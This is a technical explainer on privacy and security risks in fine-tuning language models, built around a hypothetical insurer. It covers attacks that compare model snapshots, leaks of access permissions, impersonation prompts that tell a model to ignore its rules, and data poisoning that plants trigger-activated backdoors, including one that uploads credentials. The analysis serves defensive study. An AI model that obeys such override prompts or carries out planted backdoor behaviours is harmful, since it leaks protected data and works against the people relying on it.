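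Correcting a record can also expose it. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, changed one person's details in a training set and retrained a small model. In census data, when a person's status changed from married to divorced, an attacker who knew the rest of the record correctly guessed the new status in 32% of trials with both versions of the model and in 12% with only the new one. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. Rare values were the most exposed. In loan data, the attacker identified a borrower's move from California to New York in 6% of trials and a move from California to South Dakota in 65%.

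### A year of weekly releases

An attacker with access to many versions of a model can also work out when a record entered the training data and when it left. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that trains on its users' recent questions. Someone who falls ill may ask about symptoms for a few weeks and stop after recovering, and those questions may later be removed from the training data. The dates would then show roughly when the person was ill.

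Fu and colleagues simulated 40 updates to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. Each update changed 1% of the training data and used an adapter. The attacker already had the text of a record and measured how well each version predicted it. A small neural network, trained on imitation models to detect when a record was added or removed, then processed the 40 measurements in order. When the attack identified a version as trained on the record, it was right 96% to 99% of the time, and it found 75% to 92% of the versions that were.

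Comparing only neighbouring versions did much worse. Only 32% to 58% of its placements were right, and it found under half of the versions. The team's tests on a smaller model suggest this is because a record's score kept moving after the record had left the training data, sometimes by as much as when it entered or left. Missing versions also weakened the attack. On the smaller model, a score that accounts for both error types fell from 90% to 73% when the attacker had half of the versions, and to 48% with a quarter.

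The insurer's gateway serves only the newest snapshot, so an outsider would have to ask the same questions every week and save the answers. The saved answers are enough for the timing attack, which tests a text the attacker already has. They are less useful for beam search, where each question depends on earlier answers, so the attacker would need to put new questions to the old version. Keeping the release schedule secret wouldn't help much, because an outsider may be able to detect when the model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the token probabilities of commercially hosted models and detected three changes to one DeepSeek model at the provider Fireworks between June and December 2025.

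### Padding the update and limiting the output

Mixing private records with harmless new data does little to hide them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained models with extra public data, up to the size of the original dataset, and the score of their planted phrase hardly changed. Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, and their attack became only slightly less successful.

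The order of training matters more. When the Microsoft team trained on the private data first and then on other public data, and released only the final model, the planted phrase's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. Releasing monthly instead of weekly would give the insurer only part of this benefit, because each release would still come right after training on the last week's tickets. To get the rest, the insurer would have to finish each round of training on data that contains nothing private.

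Limiting the probabilities that an interface returns also helps. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues let the attacker see only the most likely next tokens from the updated model. As this list got shorter, the phrases the search found became less specific to the private data, while the answers a normal user received stayed the same. Brzozowski and colleagues say their method doesn't work with such a list because it needs the full set of probabilities from both models.

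An interface that returns only text still gives away some of this information, because an attacker can ask for the next word many times and count the answers. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, did this with GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. They sampled ten next words at each position and gave partial credit for words close in meaning to the actual next word. At a false positive rate of 5%, they detected an average of 42% of the texts the models had trained on. They studied one version of each model and text from its original training, so this is only indirect evidence about snapshots.

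An attacker who sees only text should still be able to check a particular guess by counting how often each version produces it. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a digit in a phone number from 10% to 90%, ten samples from each version would nearly always show the change. A rise from 1% to 4%, like that of "Moorfield", would often not show even in a hundred samples. A full beam search would need about 3.5 million requests at a hundred samples per query, and it would still miss most rare first words. Returning only text therefore makes unknown phrases much harder to discover, but it offers less protection to a customer whose details the attacker can partly guess.

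### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's records, can change what a training run produces. Let F be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[F(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the limit, and delta (δ) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker tests whether a ticket was in the training data, and the test comes back positive 10% of the time when the ticket wasn't there. At an epsilon of 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so the test can come back positive at most about 11% of the time when the ticket was there, and the attacker learns very little. At an epsilon of 5, e^ε is about 148, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The limit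 holds for any attack on the released model, including attacks not yet invented.

Training normally averages the gradients of a batch of records, where a gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction of one record. The private version adds two steps:

1. The program clips each record's gradient, which means that it scales down any gradient longer than a fixed bound L. With L = 1, a strange ticket with a gradient of length 8 shrinks to an eighth of its size.
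2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to L.

The program then divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights. Clipping prevents any one ticket from shifting the sum by more than L, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Patterns shared by thousands of tickets add up and stay visible above the noise.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that differential privacy made their small network much less accurate. It predicted about 23% of next tokens correctly without privacy, 13.3% at an epsilon of 111 and 11.9% at an epsilon of 5. The score of a planted phrase fell from 3.94 to almost zero at both epsilon values. Even an epsilon of 111, which guarantees practically nothing, stopped the attack, but the private models were so poor that they mostly predicted the most common words and could leak little.

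That network had to learn English from 900,000 tokens despite the noise. An adapter on a model that already writes well has less to learn, so it could lose much less accuracy. In a more recent test, however, Wu and colleagues added noise to the gradients while fine-tuning Phi-1.5 without the deleted data. Once there was enough noise to cancel most of an attacker's advantage from having both versions, the model did barely better on the remaining data than before any fine-tuning. They added noise without clipping, so the result has no epsilon and probably overstates how much accuracy a well-tuned method would lose. Fu and colleagues also found that differential privacy weakened their timing attack but often reduced accuracy.

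Even with better engineering, the new model could not be much more useful than the old one if the insurer hid everything about a week's tickets, including the Moorfield recall. Differential privacy can protect individual customers while the model learns what many of them have in common, but it can't also keep that shared information secret.

### What repetition costs

Each training run on the same record uses up some of its protection. Under basic composition the epsilons simply add up, so 52 weekly runs at 0.1 come to 5.2. Advanced composition gives a tighter total for many small runs, in exchange for a small extra delta, δ′. For k runs,

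ε_total = ε √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 52, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = one in a million, the two terms are 3.79 and 0.55, for a total of about 4.3. This is a modest improvement over simple addition, which gives the lower figure for the first 34 weeks. The factor e^ε in the definition rises from 1.1 for one release to about 77 for the year. Any deltas of the individual runs also add up.

These totals assume that every run uses the record again, as happens when a firm retrains on its full history. If the insurer trains only on each week's new tickets, each ticket is used in one run. Later runs start from weights that the ticket influenced, but they don't use the ticket itself, so its epsilon stays at 0.1.

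A customer who writes every week has a new ticket in every run, so a guarantee for single tickets protects her less than a customer who writes once. If a run has an epsilon of 0.1 for one ticket, its epsilon for a group of five tickets is 0.5. The table shows the totals for a year under basic composition, ignoring delta.

| Weekly training data | One ticket from the first week | A customer who sends one ticket a week |
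|---|---|---|
| Full history | 5.2 | 137.8 |
| New tickets only | 0.1 | 5.2 |

Her total epsilon is 137.8 because the first run contains one of her tickets, the second contains two, and the last contains 52, which makes 1,378 uses at 0.1 each. An epsilon that large provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. The insurer could instead combine all of a customer's tickets in a run and clip their joint gradient. Each run would then have an epsilon of 0.1 for the whole customer, however often she wrote, and her total for the year would be 5.2 under either schedule. But the model would learn less from the people who write most.

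Deletion requests undo part of the benefit of training on new tickets only. If a customer asks in November to have a March ticket removed, the insurer has to go back to the last snapshot before that ticket and repeat the training for every later week. The other tickets from those weeks go through training a second time, which doubles their epsilon to 0.2. If such requests came in every week, the insurer would be retraining on much of its history, and the total epsilon for an old ticket would climb back towards 5.2.

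## How fine-tuning removes document permissions

An attacker needs some skill to extract a customer's phone number from a model, but an employee can learn something he shouldn't without trying, just by using one at work. Suppose the insurer trains a second model, for its own staff, on internal documents. One of them, D4, is a plan to close the Leeds office in May, and only Ana, the director, may open it. Dev, who works in IT and has never seen the plan, asks the model to draft an advert for a technician in Leeds. The draft mentions that the job will move to another city in the spring.

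If Dev had tried to open the plan itself, the file store would have checked D4's access control list and refused. The training program has no such check. It adds up the weight changes computed from each document. If D4's change to a certain weight is an increase of 0.003 and the staff handbook's is a decrease of 0.001, the weight goes up by 0.002, with no record of how much of that came from D4. The finished model computes P(y | x), the probability of an answer y given a question x. The user's identity is not part of the formula, so every user gets answers from weights trained on all the documents.

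### Leaks in other words

Dev now knows from the draft advert that the office is closing, which the access control list was meant to keep secret. But the advert doesn't copy any sentences from the plan, so a test that counts word-for-word matches, like most of the extraction tests on phone numbers and news texts, would find no leak.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that this follows from the purpose of fine-tuning, which is to make a model absorb what the documents contain. They also point out that much of what companies keep secret isn't personal data. A scrubber would find no name or account number to remove from a closure plan. Data loss prevention tools, which search outgoing text for things like card numbers, can't trace an answer to the training document it came from or check whether the reader may open that document. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but a closure plan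 may be spread across dozens of emails and meeting minutes.

### The all-documents rule

In September 2025 Bhatt and colleagues proposed a strict rule: a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its fine-tuning data. Anything the model reveals to that person then comes from either the public base model or documents they could have opened anyway. This guarantee holds regardless of how much the model memorised or how clever the questions are, provided the access lists are correct. A file that somebody opened to the whole company by mistake would pass the check.

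The rule makes the choice of training data awkward, because one restricted document can shut out nearly everyone. Suppose the insurer has five documents and four members of staff:

| Document | Ana | Ben | Chi | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, staff handbook | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D2, claims guide | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D3, fraud checklist | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D4, closure plan | yes | no | no | no |
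| D5, IT contract | yes | no | no | yes |

If the insurer trains a model on all five documents, only Ana may use it. For all four people to use the model, the insurer must train it on the handbook alone.

### Finding the best combination

The table can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each document, a point for each person, and a line from each person to every document they may read. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of people in which a line joins every person to every document. Any biclique satisfies the rule, so the insurer can train a model on the documents in a biclique and give the model to the people in that biclique.

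If an administrator already knows who should have the model, a program only has to go through the files once and keep those that all of these people may read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most lines, where the number of lines is the number of documents multiplied by the number of people. This favours models trained on many documents and available to many staff.

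Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. The obvious method is to try every possible group of people, but while four people form only 15 groups, 40 people form more than a trillion. Programs that skip groups that cannot yield the largest biclique are faster, but they are still slow on graphs with many lines, which company graphs tend to have.

The heuristic behind Copilot Tuning tries only groups that already appear as some document's access control list:

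1. Take one of the distinct lists as the group of people.
2. Collect every document that all of them may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard the result if it has too few people or documents, and otherwise count its lines.
5. Repeat for the other lists and keep the result with the most lines.

The five documents have four distinct lists between them.

| Starting list | Documents | People | Lines |
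|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chi, Dev | D1 | All four | 4 |
| Ana, Ben, Chi | D1, D2, D3 | Ana, Ben, Chi | 9 |
| Ana | All five | Ana | 5 |
| Ana, Dev | D1, D5 | Ana, Dev | 4 |

The best choice is to train the model on D1 to D3 and give it to Ana, Ben and Chi. This leaves Dev without a model and D4 and D5 out of the training data.

Here the heuristic finds the true maximum, as it always does when the best group of people matches one of the lists. When no list matches, it can fail to find the maximum. Suppose one file were open to Ana, Ben and Chi and another to Ana, Ben and Dev. The heuristic would choose one file and three people, which gives three lines, while training on both files for Ana and Ben would give four. Bhatt and colleagues expect such failures to be uncommon, because in most companies a few groups control access to a very large number of files.

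The number of lines is also a crude measure of value. The heuristic would drop D5 even if it were the one document that would make the model useful. Giving important people or documents more weight is one extension the paper leaves for later.

Customers of Copilot Tuning choose which security groups will use the model. According to an early version of Microsoft's FAQ, the tool excludes from training any file those groups can't read, and suggests other groups that would let it include more files.

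### What the rule costs

The five documents have 13 lines, and the best single model keeps nine of them. The other four are permissions that Ana and Dev hold but can't use through the model. That may be tolerable, but the rule restricts the insurer's customer-facing assistant much more. Its training data is other people's tickets, which no customer may read, so the rule would bar every customer from using it.

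Restricting the model to support staff wouldn't solve this. Bhatt and colleagues apply the rule to everyone involved in an interaction, including the person who will receive an email that the model helps to write. When that person is outside the company and no suitable model exists, their fallback is a general public model. The insurer could still train on published help articles, but it wanted the model to learn from the tickets. Taken literally, the rule would prevent companies from training customer-service models on customer conversations.

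### One adapter for each access list

A company can keep all 13 lines by training several small models instead of one. *SEQR* (2025) describes *AdapterSwap*, a method that splits the training data among separate LoRA adapters and controls access to each. With one adapter per distinct list, the insurer would need four: one for D1, one for D2 and D3 together, one for D4 and one for D5. When Ben asks a question, the server loads the public base model with two adapters, the one for D1 and the one shared by D2 and D3. For Dev, it loads the base model with the adapters for D1 and D5.

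This obeys the all-documents rule only if the company trains each adapter separately, starting from the public base. Then nobody uses weights that a document forbidden to them has changed. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) recommends separate training for isolation and auditing, but also allows joint training because it can be faster. With joint training, the closure plan could affect an adapter that Ben uses. The paper's scheme also includes "defended" adapters for less privileged requests. These can be trained on masked versions of the documents, so they are only as safe as the masking, and masking names wouldn't hide the closure of an office.

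The practical difficulties come from the number of lists, which might run to thousands at a large company. Some adapters would have only a document or two to train on, and a person with access to many files would need many adapters at once. *PermDoRA* (2026) combines a user's permitted adapters into one and studies how they interfere with one another. It tests the result with membership inference and offers no formal privacy guarantee. Training one adapter per department would take fewer resources than training one per list, but a department's files rarely all have the same readers. If the claims adapter were trained on one memo for managers only, ordinary claims staff could no longer use it under the rule.

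### Teaching a model who may ask

Another approach trains one model on everything and adds the user's role to the question. The model then computes P(y | x, r), the probability of response y given question x and role r. For a forbidden request, the model should assign all the probability to a refusal. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, using two invented organisations with 20 roles each. Some of their models only decided whether to grant a request, while others wrote the answer or refusal.

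The most accurate deciding models were right 90.0% of the time on one dataset and 89.3% on the other, but they did worse in the cases that matter most. They wrongly granted 19% and 25% of requests from people with a real but insufficient role. When the role was malformed, such as "01.02" instead of "1.2", one model granted about half of the requests and the other about two-thirds. Both models refused nearly all requests from roles outside the organisation.

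Models that wrote their own answers were generally less accurate. The team also tried requests that began with false claims such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". One deciding model handled 70% of them correctly, or 87% after training on examples of such requests. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that a separate adapter for each department might leak less, with some loss of quality, but they didn't test this.

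### Steering the model's internal activations

A model can also be left as it is and corrected while it writes. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that telling a model the user's permission level shifts these numbers in a regular way. In the two models they studied, 13 and 17 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. Their method learns a small set of such directions, R, and adjusts the hidden state h along them:

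z = Rh

h_new = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z)

Here z describes the hidden state in terms of the permission-related directions. W and b are small sets of numbers learned for each permission level, and α sets the strength of the correction. An α of about 0.5 worked best, because weaker corrections left leaks and stronger ones also suppressed information the user was allowed to see.

The team tested this on medical records with four user roles and four permission levels. The table gives the share of answers that disclosed information the user wasn't permitted to see. The attack prompts told the model to ignore its rules or to pretend that the user was an administrator.

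| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama with attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | not reported |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
| *PERMIT* | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Answers stayed about as complete and accurate as before, so the method didn't achieve its low leakage by refusing everything. But the restricted information was in the model's input each time, and the original weights stayed fixed, so the experiment gives little indication of whether the same correction would stop a model from revealing a closure plan it had learned in fine-tuning.

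*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no training. It averages the hidden states from sample questions for each department, then pushes the hidden states for a user's question towards the average for the user's department and away from the others. If they are too far from where they should be, the model refuses to answer. Violation rates were 0.5% to 0.9% on three models. This measure counts restricted terms, so it could miss a paraphrase, and even the uncontrolled models scored under 5%. Attacks in which the user posed as someone else are a better test, and these succeeded 8.4% to 10.1% of the time, compared with about 90% without any control.

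### Is probable protection enough?

Bhatt and colleagues object that filters and special training methods only make a leak less likely, and that a determined employee can keep trying. Repeated attempts can make a leak likely even when each one will probably fail. If each impersonation attempt has an 8.4% to 10.1% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 58% to 66% chance of succeeding at least once. At *PERMIT*'s 1% success rate, the chance is 63% over a hundred attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and some secrets may never leak, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Sun and colleagues accept the basic point. They disclaim any formal guarantee and present their method as an addition to existing access control.

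The objection is decisive for a document like the closure plan, where one leak does all the damage. It is weaker for a claims guide that Dev isn't supposed to read but could do little harm with. A small chance of disclosing the guide may be worth accepting to get a model that the whole office can use.

It also doesn't apply to separate adapters, because the server either loads an adapter or doesn't. A company with few enough access lists therefore faces a less stark choice between certain protection and useful data. Zhang and colleagues think that adapters are expensive to train and scale poorly when permissions change. Although they are promoting an alternative, their second criticism applies to all these designs to some degree.

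### When someone loses access

Suppose the insurer has trained its model on D1 to D3 for Ana, Ben and Chi, and Chi then moves to marketing and loses access to D2. Under the all-documents rule, she loses access to the whole model, and the insurer doesn't need to retrain it. If the insurer instead lets only Ana read D2, Ben and Chi must both stop using the model until a new one is ready. All three could use a model trained only on D1 and D3.

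According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Copilot Tuning records permissions at the time of tuning. Its stored copy of the files doesn't reflect later changes to the originals or inherit their retention and data-loss policies. The owner of a tuned agent (an assistant built on the model) can also change who may use it at any time. To keep to the rule, a company would have to compare the agent's users with the current access list for every training document whenever either changed. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to future work. The early version of Microsoft's FAQ sensibly advised treating each model as a copy of its training data.

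Steering methods work better when a person changes jobs, because the company only has to pass the new role to the model. This could also work with a role-aware model if the role already existed. But if the company changes what a role may see, the old rules are still in the weights, and Almheiri and colleagues didn't address how to add or alter roles without retraining.

### When a customer demands deletion

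Taking away someone's access doesn't help with a deletion request, because the customer wants her data gone for every user. Full retraining is the most thorough remedy, but the insurer must also remove her tickets from the training store, or Saturday's run could put her data back into the model.

Microsoft required Copilot Tuning customers to retrain their agents after a deletion request. According to itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, the plan for 2026 was to pause tuning, keep existing tuned agents running, and preview a replacement in September. A customer that received a deletion request between the pause and the preview could delete the agent, which also removes the model and its stored copy of the files, but couldn't retrain it in Copilot Tuning.

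Using separate adapters reduces the retraining needed to delete a customer's data. If the insurer kept a year's tickets in 52 weekly adapters, each trained from the public base, it could delete the one containing the customer's ticket and retrain it on the rest of that week's tickets, about 40,000 instead of two million. Under its present method, each week's adapter starts from the previous one, so deleting one adapter achieves much less because every later adapter retains some of its training. The insurer would also have to find any copies of the model into which engineers had merged the adapter, since those weights would still contain the customer's data.

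Machine unlearning takes even less compute. A common method reverses the usual training step for the unwanted text and continues normal training on other text to limit the damage. The model may then stop producing the unwanted text when asked, but the *TRACE* attack recovered most of the deleted texts by comparing the weights before and after unlearning.

That result doesn't show that someone with only the new version could do the same. Unlearning might therefore serve as a stopgap until the next full retraining, provided the insurer destroys or locks away the old snapshot. If outsiders may already have a copy of that snapshot, unlearning is a poor substitute for retraining.

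### Checking permissions at each question

Retrieval avoids most of these problems because the documents keep their access control lists. According to Microsoft's training material, when Microsoft 365 Copilot fetches material for an answer, it reads only what the current user may access. If Chi loses access to D2 in the morning, the search can leave D2 out of her answers that afternoon, as long as the index is up to date.

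Checking only the permissions of the person who asks isn't always enough. If Ana uses an assistant to write to Dev, it could fetch the fraud checklist, which she is allowed to read but he isn't, and put part of it in the email. Bhatt and colleagues would check the permissions of everyone who will see the result, and ask for Ana's consent before using anything Dev isn't allowed to read. This would also block attacks in which Dev hides an instruction to the assistant in an email to Ana.

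A company can combine the two methods by training on documents that all the model's users may read and retrieving the others for users allowed to read them. The insurer could train on D1 to D3 for Ana, Ben and Chi, give Dev the public base model, and retrieve D4 for Ana, D5 for Ana and Dev, and D1 for Dev. All 13 lines would then be usable. This would fail if the Friday export job copied the users' conversation logs into the training store. The logs include the retrieved documents, so the closure plan would go into Saturday's training run without its access control list.

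## How few poisoned records it takes

The Friday export also copies text written by outsiders, some of whom may want to change how the insurer's model behaves. Poisoning means placing records in training data for that purpose. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains on the attacker's records, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model.

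Most research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests Quito. In some of the training examples, the attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. After training, the model agrees with wrong suggestions whenever those words appear. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100%. The model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it did before, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice anything.

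### Who can write to live data

Customers, contractors, staff and anyone else who knows the support address can add to the insurer's training data without breaking into its systems. Many companies train models on shared documents too, which any colleague or supplier with editing rights can change. An attacker can also poison the training data through ratings.

But a customer writes only half of a ticket, and staff write the reply. In the experiments below, the attacker usually had the big advantage of choosing both the question and the answer. A customer could get some of that control if the insurer trained on whole emails, or if staff tended to repeat a customer's wording. He could also try what Fendley and colleagues call a clean-label attack, in which every record has a correct answer. For example, he could put an odd phrase in many small claims that staff would approve anyway, so that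 the model learns to associate the phrase with approval. An attack would be much easier for a dishonest employee, who writes the replies himself.

### Why clean tickets don't cancel poisoned ones

A simplified model shows why a few records can be enough. Let one weight, w, raise the score of the answer "approved" when a ticket contains the attacker's phrase. Each training step changes it by

Δw = η(y − p)x

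Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and p is the probability the model gives to "approved". The label y is 1 if the reply in the training data says "approved" and 0 otherwise, and x is 1 if the ticket contains the phrase and 0 otherwise. Every poisoned ticket pushes w up until p is close to 1. Tickets without the phrase have x = 0, so they don't change w, no matter how many there are.

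In a real model, many inputs share the same weights, so clean tickets do have some effect on the backdoor. But they push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out. Suppose each poisoned ticket pushes the weights one unit towards the backdoor, while each clean ticket pushes them 0.01 units towards or away from it at random. Then 250 poisoned tickets add up to 250 units. The typical total for 40,000 clean tickets is 0.01 × √40,000, or 2 units, and for two million it is about 14.

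Research on simpler models broadly supports this picture. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a backdoor's gradients are at right angles to those of the normal task, so learning one hardly disturbs the other. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a study of image classifiers, found that poisoned examples had much larger gradients than clean ones. Their gradients also had a more consistent direction, which the study attributes to the poisoned examples all leading to the same answer. It adds that these examples can't dominate training when they make up only 0.1% of the data. However, a backdoor doesn't need to dominate training if the clean examples barely counteract it.

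### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest test of this idea in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of general text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained each combination three times. Extra runs with half or double the clean text for the two smaller models brought the total to 72 models.

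Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, and the team counted it as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50. Perplexity is higher the harder a text is to predict. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

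The minimum for this behaviour is therefore between 100 and 250 documents. Gibberish is about the simplest output an attacker could aim for, and the result is of little help in estimating how many records an attacker would need for a subtler behaviour or in fine-tuning.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to the insurer's Saturday run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-looking words followed. The training data contained harmless questions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and always an equal number of poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. The team varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made one pass over the data, and took the median of five runs.

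A hundred times more clean data made very little difference. The team fitted a formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the team notes that many other formulas would behave similarly over the same range. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

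The team then ran the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That model needed more poisoned examples than Llama, and the team couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish its training details. In a second test, the trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

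The position of the poisoned examples in training mattered more than the amount of clean data. On Llama, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came first, the clean training that followed removed most of the effect. When they all came last, 100 examples worked well but 20 did not, and even large numbers did little if the learning rate fell steadily during the run. So if the insurer's program reads tickets in date order, an attacker would do better to send a few poisoned tickets every day than to send them all on Friday. Spreading them out also makes them harder to notice.

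The learning rate also had a large effect. For the German behaviour, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1. The insurer could lower its learning rate so that an attacker would need more poisoned tickets, but the model would also learn more slowly from legitimate ones.

### Results from 2026

Several 2026 papers report backdoors planted with fewer than 100 poisoned examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) made models mention a chosen name in one type of task, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) made an adapter misclassify text. More complicated behaviours took far more examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reached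 2026, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's script.

| Source | Stage of training | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonForge* | Fine-tuning | 10 out of 1,000 | 38.8% average success across 12 models |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning | 15 | 31% success |
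| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning | 19 | 56% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | 90 | 91% average success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | Never reached 90% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 or more | Often reached 90% success |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 | 0% success |

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The number of poisoned examples predicted whether the model learned the backdoor, while their share of the data had no steady relationship with the outcome. Near the number needed, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among models that learned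 the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones almost never showed it without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

The zero in the last row of the table doesn't directly contradict the 250-document study, because Hu and colleagues tested their models after several further stages of clean training, while Souly and colleagues tested theirs during and straight after pretraining. Even so, with 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent produced the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, despite having 32 attempts at each. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the figure was 92.7%. The low-dose results come from single runs, but they make it hard to treat 250 documents as a general rule.

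A fixed number of poisoned records can also make a model leak other people's data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker contributed 100 examples to a shared fine-tuning dataset. The rate at which the attacker could extract near-verbatim training text from one model stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

### When the share does matter

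The number of poisoned records is a worse guide when an attacker wants to change a model's behaviour in general, without a trigger. Clean examples then counteract the poison, because they show the model the opposite of what the attacker wants. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared the two cases on Qwen3-8B, using poison that taught the model to consult an outside source instead of answering directly. This took 40 to 45 poisoned examples with a trigger and about 3,000 without one.

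Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found an attack whose success depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned, rather than the number. They told a model to love a certain subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject, but other models trained on the rest still came to like it. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. Nobody could supply 40% of the insurer's tickets by email, but a firm that sold it ready-made training conversations could poison that share of its training data.

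Broader effects in pretraining also grow with the poisoned share of the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) placed biased comments in public discussions and measured how often a small model preferred the name the comments favoured. The preference rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens and by 19 points at 0.1%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss in a model's general quality rises with the poisoned share, roughly as a power law.

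### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. But a copy trained on those lists and 100,000 more, which the model had written for other users without the instruction, answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

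Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to pick the task. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. The team's simple model of this gives the share of the behaviour that a trigger brings out:

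L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1).

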